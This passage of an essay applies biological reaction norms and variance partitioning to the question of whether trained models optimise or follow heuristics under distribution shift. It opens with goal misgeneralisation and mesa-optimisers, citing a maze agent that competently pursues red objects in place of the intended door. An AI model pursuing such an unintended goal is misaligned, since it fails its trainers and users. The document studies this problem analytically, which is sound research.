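# Telling adaptive optimisers from brittle heuristics in trained models under distribution shift

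## Trained models, distribution shift and the biology of flexible behaviour

A machine-learning model can do well in training for two different reasons. It may work out which action will bring about a certain result in each situation, or it may have acquired responses that happened to suit its training. The two kinds of model can behave identically until conditions change, so predicting what a model will do in new conditions requires a way to tell them apart. Biologists face a related problem with plants and animals, because some traits adjust to the environment and others hold steady. For more than a century, biologists have measured the difference by raising genetically identical organisms in different environments.

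*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained in mazes, where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would both score perfectly. In new mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the first agent still goes to the door, while the second goes just as efficiently to a red object that earns nothing. Researchers call the second agent's behaviour goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one the trainers meant to instil. Hubinger and colleagues note that an agent might also simply get lost in the new mazes.

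Each agent leaves training with a policy, a rule for turning inputs into actions, which stays fixed once training ends. The training distribution is the set of situations in training, weighted by how often each came up. A distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the model now encounters. Blue doors are out of distribution for these agents because training contained none. Situations that occurred in training, but so rarely that they had almost no weight, are also called out of distribution.

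A fixed policy can still produce varied behaviour because its inputs vary. A language model given a few examples of an invented code in its prompt can often continue in that code, although its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have not changed. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) contrast this in-context learning with in-weights learning, which stores a response in the weights during training.

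They also built a test that sets the two against each other. Small Transformers (the network design behind today's language models) learned to label images of handwritten characters from 1,623 classes, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. Every prompt showed two labelled images and then a third to label, and one of the first two was always the same character as the third. A model could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights, and where the prompt was accurate both routes gave the same answer. Ku and colleagues then wrote prompts whose labels came from a separate, independently drawn assignment, and measured the model's error against each of the two possible answers. Their score is

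S = E(weights) / (E(context) + E(weights)),

where E(weights) is the error measured against the stored answer and E(context) the error against the prompt's answer. A score near 1 means that the model relies on the prompt, and a score near 0 that it relies on its weights. The logic is that of the blue doors: find inputs on which two policies that agreed in training have to disagree.

### What a model optimises for

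An observer would say that each maze agent has a goal, but there may be nothing inside the agent that corresponds to it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the purpose that an outside process optimised a system to serve and the goal, if any, that the system itself optimises for. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but which does no searching itself.

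Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that improve the score, and they call it the base optimiser. Sometimes the trained model also runs such a search. They call that kind of model a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below"; a plainer name is learned optimiser.

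A learned optimiser for mazes would generate candidate routes, predict where each one leads, and take the one that scores best. To make these predictions, it needs a world model, which is an internal representation of how the environment responds to actions. A heuristic, by contrast, is a learned response to a cue, an observable feature of the environment, and involves no comparison of outcomes. One example is the rule of always keeping the wall on one's left. If all the walls of a maze are connected, this rule leads an agent through every corridor and so eventually to the door. The agent takes a different path through each maze without comparing possible paths.

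Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective a model uses in its search from its behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Everything, even a brick, has a behavioural objective if "do what a brick does" counts as one, so successfully describing a model as pursuing a goal proves little about how the model works.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. A network that scores four possible moves and takes the highest looks like a very small search, but the scores may be habits learned in training, with no prediction of where any move leads. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and they are unsure whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. Their definition does make being an optimiser a matter of internal structure, so deciding a case requires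 evidence about that structure, and input-output behaviour can only be a clue.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea by comparing training to evolution. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while human brains run their own searches, sometimes for goals that don't help spread the person's genes, such as a life without children. They offer this as an evocative analogy and expect it to fail under close scrutiny. Biology's methods for describing how one organism's traits depend on its surroundings are a more exact thing to borrow.

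### Reaction norms, plasticity and canalisation

An organism's genotype is its hereditary make-up, and its phenotype is its observable traits, including behaviour. Peirson, in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, traces the study of the relationship between them back to experiments at Lunz in Austria in the first decade of the twentieth century. The zoologist Richard Woltereck worked with *Daphnia*, a water flea that reproduces asexually, which let him raise lines of animals with the same genotype. He gave them different levels of nutrients and plotted head height against nutrient level. Each line had its own curve. In 1909 he named the full range of such responses the *Reaktionsnorm*, or reaction norm. Biologists today mostly use the term for one trait across the environments in a given study, and a model that Sara Via and Russell Lande published in 1985 represents it as a set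 of separate values, one per environment. That form suits language models because prompts seldom fall along a natural scale.

Rauw and Gomez-Raya (2015) recount in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* that Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined "genotype", thought Woltereck's term "reaction norm" was "nearly synonymous" with his own. On this view, a water flea inherits a rule that gives a head height for each level of food, rather than a fixed head height. This rule is similar to a trained model's policy.

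Voelkl and Würbel (2021), in *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility*, write the rule as a function, h(x) = E(y | x), where h(x) is the expected value of the trait y in environmental state x. If the curve is flat, the expected trait is the same in every environment. Two genotypes can have curves that meet at one value of x and differ elsewhere. Voelkl and Würbel use these facts to explain why animal experiments so often fail to replicate. A laboratory with inbred mice and standardised cages samples a narrow part of a single reaction norm, and a second laboratory may sample a different part. They do not discuss machines, but their description also suits the maze agents, whose two curves meet where all doors are red. Testing the agents only in that environment cannot show that they behave differently in others.

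Plasticity is a change in the phenotype of a fixed genotype when its environment changes. The best-known case is again in *Daphnia*, this time in response to predators rather than food. Several species grow a helmet or crest when the water contains kairomones, chemicals that predators release. The defence has drawbacks, which *Daphnia* avoids by not growing it when no predator is near. *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala* reports that many species scale the defence to the concentration of the chemical.

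Tollrian, Duggen and colleagues (2015), in *Density-dependent adjustment of inducible defenses*, measured such responses in six kinds of small aquatic prey, four of them *Daphnia*. They induced the *Daphnia*'s defences with kairomones alone, with no predator in the water. Defences rose with the predator density that the chemical indicated, and fell as the prey themselves became more crowded. The fall makes sense because a predator can eat only so much, so each animal in a crowd runs a smaller risk. But *Daphnia lumholtzi*, which grows a tall helmet in response to fish, also gauged crowding by a chemical. Animals kept at low density in filtered water from a crowded tank developed the weak defences of crowded animals.

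The response closely matches the danger in nature, but it depends entirely on cues. Behaviour can instead track a contingency (the dependence of an outcome on an action), which means it changes when that dependence changes. In the tanks without predators, a helmet gave no protection, but the animals still grew one. Evolution had already optimised the response, much as the designer had optimised the bottle cap.

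Other traits vary little when the environment changes. Conrad Waddington argued in 1942 that natural selection adjusts development to reach "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions", and he called this canalisation. According to Rauw and Gomez-Raya, Ivan Schmalhausen had independently reached a similar idea in the Soviet Union a few years earlier. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* distinguishes two uses of the word, one for a pattern across a population and the other for a mechanism in an individual's development. Only the mechanism has an obvious counterpart in a single trained model.

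Voelkl and Würbel treat plasticity and canalisation as two aspects of one reaction norm. Which one an observer sees can depend on the trait they record. A maze agent that reaches the door in every maze looks canalised if the observer records where it ends up, and plastic if the observer records its turns. It can reach the door every time only because its turns vary. Voelkl and Würbel also warn that a reaction norm is adaptive only over a certain range, and that environments far outside a species' evolutionary past can provoke harmful responses. This warning applies directly to distribution shift.

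### Weights as genotype, context as environment

Ku and colleagues compare a Transformer to *Daphnia*. The model's fixed weights correspond to the genotype, the prompt to the chemical cue, and the output to the phenotype. In-context learning is then a form of plasticity, and in-weights learning corresponds to evolution, which changes the genotype. They extend the comparison to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed a cue comes to appear without it.

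*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), one of a few other papers that use the same vocabulary, likens weights to DNA and counts instructions, conversation history and even hardware as environment. Jeong placed four language models in a simulated economy and computed a "Core Plasticity Index" from how far each model's mix of actions shifted between conditions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored near zero, and Jeong describes its behaviour as heavily canalised. Mistral scored highest, at only 0.057. Yet Mistral's survival rate in the game was 95% under a "citizen" persona and 15% under a "merchant" one, so a model can look steady or volatile depending on which trait the experimenter records and which feature of the environment they vary. Because the study tested only four models in one game, it is weak evidence of how any of them behaves in general.

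Ku and colleagues claim only that the function is similar, not the mechanism, and the analogy is inexact in several ways. A helmet takes time to grow, whereas a model's output can change completely from one prompt to the next, which makes it more like an animal's behaviour than its anatomy. *Daphnia* also passes on effects of the environment. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, which *Daphnia as an Emerging Epigenetic Model Organism* reviews, mothers exposed to kairomones bore young with helmets even when the young were never exposed to the chemical. A model with frozen weights carries no such effect over to a fresh prompt unless its operators supply stored notes from earlier sessions, and those notes are part of the context. Weights also hold far more than heredity does, including facts and skills that an animal would have to learn within its lifetime. The randomness of many language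 models is less of a problem for the analogy, because a reaction norm plots an expected value and allows for scatter around it.

The word "plasticity" can mislead here, because machine-learning researchers already use it for something else. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new training signals. The paper measures this by training the network briefly from its current weights on randomly chosen new targets and recording how far its final error falls below a baseline. Networks can lose this ability. In one demonstration, a network memorised random labels for images of handwritten digits, then the experimenters reshuffled the labels and continued training from the existing weights. Under the default settings of a common training algorithm, most of the network's units soon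 stopped responding, and it failed at a task that a fresh network could solve perfectly.

Plasticity here means how well training can still change a model's weights, whereas in the biological sense it means that behaviour varies while the weights stay fixed. A model could be nearly untrainable and still respond to every change in its prompt.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity by behaviour alone, which brings them closer to the biologists. An agent's plasticity is the greatest amount of information that its observations can carry into its later actions, over a chosen set of environments. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero. So does any agent in a single environment that can unfold in only one way, because its observations could not have been different. The measure counts any influence of observations on actions,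 useful or not, so an agent that swerved in response to random colours would score well.

### Flexible behaviour without optimisation, and the reverse

Whether behaviour is flexible or fixed is a separate question from whether it comes from optimisation or heuristics. The table below takes its rows from Hubinger and colleagues and its columns from the biologists, and combining them goes further than either source does.

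| | Behaviour varies across the environments tested | Behaviour is the same in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Compares outcomes (optimiser)** | A planner that searches each new maze for the shortest route to the door | A planner that searches every maze and always turns left, because left is always shortest |
| **Does not compare outcomes (heuristic)** | A lookup table with a stored move for each cue; the helmet of *Daphnia* | An agent that turns left whatever it observes |

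A lookup table is the clearest case of flexibility without optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be an optimiser, and that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The nine squares allow at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements of crosses, noughts and blanks, few enough to store a move for each. An observer who saw only the moves would see a player that blocked every threat and took every chance to win.

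A maze on a five-by-five grid has 40 interior walls that may be present or absent, which makes about 1.1 trillion layouts. A model that copes with layouts drawn at random from that set has not memorised them in a lookup table. It may still be using a heuristic, since the short rule of keeping the wall on one's left works in a great many of these layouts.

When turning left is always best, a planner and an agent that turns left whatever it observes both have flat reaction norms, and tests cannot distinguish them. If the door moves to the right, the planner's next search returns a different route, while the other agent still turns left. Constant behaviour is therefore weak evidence against optimisation unless some of the test environments reward a change.

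Optimisers can also be brittle. The wall-following agent breaks down in a maze with free-standing walls, where it can circle one block forever, but the colour of the doors doesn't affect it. A planner can handle free-standing walls if its world model represents them correctly. But if its objective is "reach something red", it will find the shortest way to a red object even when that is the wrong one.

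## Measuring how behaviour changes across environments

A planner and an agent that always turns left differ only when the door moves, so an experimenter has to record their behaviour in several environments and compare the reaction norms. The simplest reaction norm is a straight line,

h(x) = a + bx,

where x is the state of the environment. The intercept, a, is the expected behaviour when x = 0, and the slope, b, is the change in behaviour for each one-unit change in x.

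Suppose two language models manage people's files and sometimes ask for permission before deleting one. Model A asks in 20% of runs when the file is unimportant, 50% when it is moderately important and 80% when it is vital. Model B asks in 50% of runs, however important the file is. If the experimenter codes the levels of importance as −1, 0 and 1, both models have an intercept of 0.5, but A has a slope of 0.3 and B has a slope of 0.

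### Individual lines, curves and lists

Behavioural ecologists fit lines like these to populations of animals. Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioural reaction norms*, proposed a single framework for two things that researchers had usually studied separately: an animal's average level of behaviour across contexts, or "personality", and its plasticity. *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms* gives the usual equation, which in slightly adapted notation is

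zᵢⱼ = (a₀ + aᵢ) + (b₀ + bᵢ)xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is the jth measurement of individual i, and xᵢⱼ is the environment at the time. The population's average intercept is a₀ and its average slope is b₀; individual i departs from these by aᵢ and bᵢ. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is the scatter the line does not explain. If every bᵢ is zero, the individuals have parallel lines at different heights. Models A and B have an average slope of 0.15, and each model's slope differs from that average by 0.15.

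The scatter can also be informative. *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* treats it as a third characteristic of an individual, its "predictability". For example, two models might both write reports that average 500 words, but one stays within ten words of that average while the other ranges from 100 to 900.

The intercept in the equation depends on where the experimenter puts zero. If unimportant files count as 0 instead of −1, A's intercept falls to 0.2 while B's stays at 0.5, and B now appears to have the more cautious "personality". The scatter may also change with the environment, and *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms* warns that a statistical model which assumes constant scatter can then misjudge how much the slopes vary. Changing scatter is hard to avoid with yes-or-no actions, because when a model acts with probability p,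 the variance of a single run is p(1 − p). If the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Statisticians often fit an S-shaped logistic curve to such data, which allows for the changing variance and keeps the predicted rates between 0 and 1.

A straight line can also miss a strong response altogether. A third model might ask for permission in 20% of runs with unimportant files, 80% with moderately important ones and 20% with vital ones. The best straight line through those points is flat, so an experimenter who fitted only a line would conclude that the model ignored importance. De Villemereuil and Chevin (2025), in *Partitioning the phenotypic and genetic variances of reaction norms*, handle simple curves with a squared term,

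h(x) = a + bx + cx²,

which fits the third model exactly with a = 0.8, b = 0 and c = −0.6.

They also split a curve's variance into the shares due to its slope and its curvature. If x has a mean of zero and a symmetrical distribution, the slope's share is b²V(x)/V(h) and the curvature's share is c²V(x²)/V(h), where V means variance across environments. The shares therefore depend on how common each environment is. In one of their examples, curvature accounts for 67% of the variance when the environments follow a normal distribution, but 44% for the same curve when they follow a uniform distribution with the same mean and variance.

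When environments have no natural order, as when a model gets the same request in the voice of a nurse, a lawyer and a child, there is no slope to estimate. We can still list the value for each environment, as in Via and Lande's model, which biologists call the character-state approach. For model A the list is (0.2, 0.5, 0.8). *Context-dependent trait covariances* points out that with two environments the list and the line are mathematically equivalent, although the line draws attention to the change and the list to the separate values. With three environments, a quadratic curve can fit any set of values exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the response is quadratic.

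### Dividing up the variance

With dozens of models and environments, a graph of all the reaction norms is hard to read. De Villemereuil and Chevin summarise such a collection by dividing the total variance of the trait, V_P, into parts. In the version they give for clones and other groups whose inheritance the experimenter cannot analyse further, the partition is

V_P = V_Plas + V_G + V_G×E + V_Res.

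- V_Plas is the variance due to average plasticity. To find it, take the mean of all genotypes in each environment, then the variance of those means across environments.
- V_G is the variance between the genotypes' overall averages.
- V_G×E is the genotype-by-environment interaction, the part of the differences between genotypes that changes from one environment to another. It is zero when all the reaction norms are parallel.
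- V_Res is the residual, which neither the genotype nor the environment predicts.

De Villemereuil and Chevin wrote for biologists, but their arithmetic works equally well if we treat each trained model as a genotype. The table below shows the steps for models A and B, weighting each environment equally.

| | Unimportant file | Moderately important file | Vital file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
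| Model A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the two | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| A minus the mean | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B minus the mean | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |

The six rates in the first two rows have a variance of 0.03. The means in the third row have a variance of 0.015, which is V_Plas. Both models average 0.5, so V_G is zero. The remainders in the last two rows have a variance of 0.015, which is the interaction. Half the variance is therefore shared plasticity and half is interaction. A test that used only moderately important files would have shown no difference between the models.

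The term "shared plasticity" is slightly misleading here because B has no plasticity. V_Plas describes the models' average behaviour, which may not match that of any individual model. Pairing A with each of two other models makes this clearer. Model C asks for permission ten percentage points more often than A in every environment, and model D reverses A's rates, asking most often about unimportant files.

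| Pair | Total variance | V_Plas | V_G | V_G×E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |
| A and C | 0.0625 | 0.06 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

A and D both respond strongly to importance, but their responses cancel out, so V_Plas is zero. An experimenter who reported only the average across models would conclude that importance made no difference.

These calculations treat the rates as exactly known, which leaves no residual. In practice, an experimenter sees single runs, in which a model either asks (1) or does not (0). A and B together ask in half of all runs, so the variance of single runs is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The reaction norms account for 0.03 of this and the residual for 0.22. The model and the importance of the file together explain only 12% of the variance between runs. Yet A is four times as likely to ask about a vital file as an unimportant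 one, so a factor that explains little of the variance can still make an important difference to behaviour.

Estimated rates also vary by chance. With 20 runs per environment and a true rate of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so two identical models could easily seem to respond differently.

The variance also depends on how the environments are weighted. If 90% of files are moderately important and the rest are split evenly between unimportant and vital, the variance in the rates of A and B drops from 0.03 to 0.0045, although neither model has changed. A test set with the same proportions as the training data may therefore give almost no weight to the environments in which two models differ.

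### Actions and outcomes

The result depends on which trait the experimenter records, as it did with the maze agent's turns and destination. For example, a room might need 0.1 kilowatts of heating for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. One heater has a thermostat set to 20 °C, and another always runs at 2 kilowatts.

| Outdoor temperature | Thermostat: heater output | Thermostat: room temperature | Fixed heater: output | Fixed heater: room temperature |
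|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 1 kW | 20 °C | 2 kW | 30 °C |
| 0 °C | 2 kW | 20 °C | 2 kW | 20 °C |
| −10 °C | 3 kW | 20 °C | 2 kW | 10 °C |

Judged by heater output, the thermostat is plastic and the fixed heater is canalised. Judged by room temperature, it is the other way round.

Biologists similarly distinguish fitness, meaning success in leaving offspring, from the traits that contribute to it. Schlichting and Smith, in *Phenotypic plasticity*, argue that natural selection should keep fitness high and steady across environments, which may require other traits to vary considerably. They cite Johnson and Koehl's study of the kelp *Nereocystis*, which moving water can tear loose. The shape and ruffling of its blades and the thickness of its stalk varied with the local waves, tides and currents, so the mechanical stress on the kelp was much the same from place to place.

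An optimiser with an accurate world model should show the thermostat's pattern, in which actions change steeply but the outcome that the objective concerns changes little. A heuristic that gives one response everywhere should show the fixed heater's pattern. This contrast can help to identify an unknown objective, since outcomes that stay steady while the actions vary are candidates. Some things, such as the height of the ceiling, stay steady whatever the actions are, so the informative outcomes are those that would have changed if the actions had not. The fixed heater shows that room temperature is one of them. In mazes with blue doors, an agent that pursues red objects will reach the door only occasionally but a red object almost every time.

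The pattern does not prove that a system optimises. A thermostat reacts to the temperature of the room without comparing the results of different actions. A heater that looked up its output in a table of outdoor temperatures would not compare them either, and it would produce the same numbers as the thermostat on all three days. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to vary something other than the outdoor temperature. Suppose someone opens a window when it is 0 °C outside, and this doubles the heat loss. The thermostat raises the output to 4 kilowatts and the room stays at 20 °C, while the heater with the table still supplies 2 kilowatts and the room cools to 10 °C.

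*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores language models on both levels at once. In one example, a user has a headache and the model chooses from a list of replies, such as suggesting a painkiller or rest in a quiet room. The experimenters then add that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model gets credit only if its first reply was helpful and it switches to a different helpful reply, so its action must change while its helpfulness stays the same. The smallest models scored lowest, and the largest models at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, came close to a perfect score. A model could still pass by having learned from text that people seldom recommend a second painkiller straight after the first, much as a heater could pass the weather test by using a table.

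Recording only actions can hide differences in outcomes. Saltz, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?*, note that fitness can show a genotype-by-environment interaction even when none of the underlying traits do. For example, two heaters with fixed outputs of 1 and 2 kilowatts differ by the same amount in all weather, but the first brings the room to 20 °C only when it is 10 °C outside, and the second only when it is 0 °C, so which does better depends on the weather.

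### Differences that appear only in new environments

Reaction norms can be similar across all the environments a population normally experiences but diverge in an unfamiliar one. Schlichting and Smith call these hidden reaction norms. Selection can lead different genotypes to produce the same trait in familiar conditions, and differences in how they would respond elsewhere have no effect until conditions change. Saltz and colleagues say that evolution filters reaction norms only across environments the population has already experienced.

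These biologists were not writing about machine learning, but their description fits the two maze agents, which behaved the same way wherever the doors were red and differently where they were blue.

The biological evidence is mixed on how often new environments reveal such differences. *Stressful environments induce novel phenotypic variation* examined the sperm performance of a salmonid fish in increasingly acidic water. Individuals' responses generally varied more as the pH fell, and varied most at pH 4, which is extremely stressful for salmonid reproduction. *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints* reports an experiment that raised northern populations under southern day lengths and southern populations under northern ones. Neither had encountered the other's day lengths for thousands of generations, but the traits studied showed no general release of hidden genetic variation.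 Two models that agree in one new environment may therefore still differ in another.

The best-known demonstration in language models is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020), which fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training data and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which produces the answer. On the standard test, their accuracies all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%.

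McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if the two share all their words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "the judge thanked the baker" does not imply "the baker thanked the judge". On simple swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The shortcut rarely gave wrong answers on the standard test, so that test could not show which copies relied on it. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is now more useful for demonstrating the method than for estimating how much today's models vary.

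Current models are still inconsistent on much closer variations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has one original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout.

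The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All 18 models could get more right given several chances than they got right consistently, by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of the fall would occur even if the four prompts were identical. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The variance partition suggests a way to separate these chance errors from sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Failures that come and go on a single prompt count towards the residual, while a model that regularly solves one version and regularly fails another is responding to the difference between them. Kelly and colleagues define separate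 scores for repeats of one prompt and for whole families, which makes this comparison possible.

They also kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore oversamples questions that models find hard, and its results don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Those failures are weak evidence about whether a model optimises, because a planner that misreads a picture will also get the answer wrong.

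### Which environments, over what range and when

A flat reaction norm shows only that behaviour did not respond to the feature the experimenter varied. Model B does not respond to the importance of a file, but it might respond strongly to a user who seems to be in a hurry. The features of a prompt are also hard to vary separately. A prompt about a vital file may be longer, or contain the word "vital", and a model may be responding to that cue rather than to the file's importance.

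The number of environments needed to test every combination of features grows quickly, since ten features with two settings each make 1,024. Varying one feature at a time requires fewer environments but misses cases where one feature matters only when another is present. This problem is also relevant to the UK AI Security Institute's factor study of language-model agents.

The range of environments is a separate choice. If the thermostat-controlled heater can supply at most 3 kilowatts, the room stays at 20 °C in all the weather in the table but drops to 10 °C when it is −20 °C outdoors. This drop cannot be inferred from the three measurements alone, so predicting behaviour outside the sampled range requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

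An ordinary reaction norm has no time axis, so the timing of the measurement also matters. Dupont, Thierry and colleagues, in *Beyond reaction norms*, point out that an organism may respond only once a change in its environment passes some threshold, and then after a delay and at a limited speed. Measuring too early will therefore underestimate its plasticity, and measuring late can miss a response that fades. Saltz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eng and colleagues recorded the activity of yeast genes at times from 5 to 120 minutes after a heat shock. For half of the gene transcripts that showed a genotype-by-environment interaction, the interaction was detectable shortly after the shock but had vanished once the yeast had acclimatised.

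Dupont and colleagues note that curves measured in constant environments have sometimes poorly predicted performance in fluctuating ones. The same concern applies to language models, which usually face a conversation or task that keeps changing, with each reply becoming part of the context for the next. Ward and colleagues distinguish stationary traits, which stay consistent over an interaction, from reflective traits, which mirror the model's own earlier behaviour in that interaction. They found that truthfulness and harmfulness could be either, depending on the context. A reaction norm based on first replies may therefore fail to predict behaviour later in a conversation.

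Agents raise a further problem because their actions affect which environments they encounter. De Villemereuil and Chevin assume that genotypes and environments are uncorrelated, and experimenters can usually ensure this by assigning the environments themselves. In a long task, however, a cautious agent and a reckless one soon face different situations, and any later difference in their behaviour may come from those situations rather than their policies. Starting both agents from the same saved point makes the comparison fair, although it may put one of them in a situation it would never have reached by itself.

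## When training produces flexible behaviour and when it fixes a response

A reaction norm shows how much behaviour changes with the environment, but not why the curve is steep for one genotype or model and flat for another. Biologists attribute the difference to the environments in which a population evolved. Training can likewise produce a model with a fixed response or one that adjusts to its situation, and researchers have tested whether similar conditions determine which.

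### When natural selection favours plasticity

According to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, selection favours plasticity when the environment is highly uncertain and cues are highly informative. Otherwise it favours a fixed phenotype. If a pond always contained fish, for example, *Daphnia* would do best to grow helmets without waiting for a chemical signal. If fish came and went, responding to the signal would be useful only if it usually meant that fish were near.

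*The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity* describes the environmental part of a cue's reliability as a correlation between the conditions when the phenotype forms and the conditions when selection acts on it. The two sets of conditions can differ in kind. For example, cool weather at one time of year may signal fewer herbivores later, so a plant could use temperature to determine how much defence to grow.

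A model by de Jong, which *The evolution of phenotypic plasticity when environments fluctuate in time and space* discusses, links reliability to the slope of the reaction norm. Let d be the environment during development and s the environment during selection, and suppose that the best value of the trait equals s. The slope then evolves to

b = Cov(d, s) / Var(d),

which is the slope of the line that best predicts s from d. If d and s vary equally, b is simply their correlation. A perfect cue gives a slope of 1 and a useless one gives a flat line. A cue with a correlation of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.5, so the organism responds half as strongly as it would to a perfect cue. A similar model by Tufto produced a shallower slope, so the exact value depends on the model's assumptions.

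Plasticity also has drawbacks. *Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity* points out that an organism can end up with the wrong phenotype because it responded to a misleading cue or because the trait took too long to grow. Plasticity also takes resources to produce and maintain. It has no benefit in a constant environment, and *Plasticity is a locally adapted trait with consequences for ecological dynamics* notes that it may erode there, especially if maintaining it takes a lot of resources.

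Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, evolved simulated agents that had to judge the value of food. The value of each ingredient switched from time to time between two settings. An agent's connection weights changed as it ate, following a learning rule that stayed fixed during its life but whose learning rate evolution could adjust. Higher learning rates evolved when the two settings were further apart, and lower ones when the feedback was noisier. With similar settings and very noisy feedback, the learning rate fell to about zero.

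As the switches became more frequent, the evolved learning rate rose to a peak and then declined, eventually to zero. In a rapidly changing environment, an agent did best by staying near the average of the two settings, because neither lasted long enough for learning to help.

### Genetic assimilation

Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, showed that a response can start out plastic and become fixed. He exposed fruit fly pupae to 40 °C for four hours. In the first heated generation, 34% of the adults had a gap in a small vein that crosses the wing, or lacked the vein. No unheated fly of the same strain had either trait. Waddington bred only from these "crossveinless" flies, heated their offspring, and repeated this for more than 20 generations.

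In each generation Waddington also left some pupae unheated. All of them developed normal wings until generation 14, when a few crossveinless flies appeared. By generation 16, 85% of the heated flies were crossveinless, and so were 1–2% of the unheated ones. He then bred from the unheated crossveinless flies, and after further selection he had four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies were crossveinless at an ordinary 25 °C. The trait no longer needed a heat shock to appear, a change he called genetic assimilation.

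*Evolution of genetic assimilation* explains the result with a threshold. A fly becomes crossveinless if it has enough of some activating factor, and a heat shock lowers the amount needed. Suppose the factor follows a normal distribution, the usual threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and heat lowers it to 0.5. Then 31% of heated flies are crossveinless, but only about one in 4,300 unheated flies. If selection raises the mean by 1.5 standard deviations, the proportions rise to 84% of heated flies and 2.3% of unheated flies. The distances in this example are invented, but the resulting proportions are close to Waddington's.

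Waddington argued that the relevant genes were already present in the original strain, because selection had an immediate effect. In a modern version of the experiment, described on the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found that new mutations can also drive the process.

Waddington chose parents only from heated flies until generation 16, so needing the heat was no disadvantage. The dependence on heat weakened anyway, as a side effect of strong selection for the crossveinless trait. Under heat, an assimilated fly looks the same as a crossveinless fly from the original strain, and only rearing flies without the heat shock shows which line still needs it.

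### When learning is worth its cost

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked when training should produce a network that learns during its lifetime and when it should produce one with a hard-coded response. They used a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm has an average reward, μ, which stays the same throughout a lifetime of T pulls but varies between lifetimes, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. σₚ therefore measures how much the tasks vary. Each pull of the risky arm gives μ plus noise with standard deviation σₗ, which determines how quickly an agent can learn μ.

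Their ideal agent pulls the risky arm n times, estimates μ, and then stays with whichever arm looks better. The estimate combines r̄, the average payoff in those trials, with the prior mean of −1:

μ̂ = (n r̄/σₗ² − 1/σₚ²) / (n/σₗ² + 1/σₚ²).

In slightly adapted notation, the best number of trials is the n that maximises

−n + (T − n) E[μ · 1(μ̂ > 0)].

Each trial of the risky arm loses 1 on average, which gives the −n. The term 1(μ̂ > 0) equals 1 if the estimate is positive, and the agent then keeps pulling the risky arm. Otherwise it equals 0, and the agent switches to the safe arm and earns nothing more. An agent that never tries the risky arm earns exactly 0.

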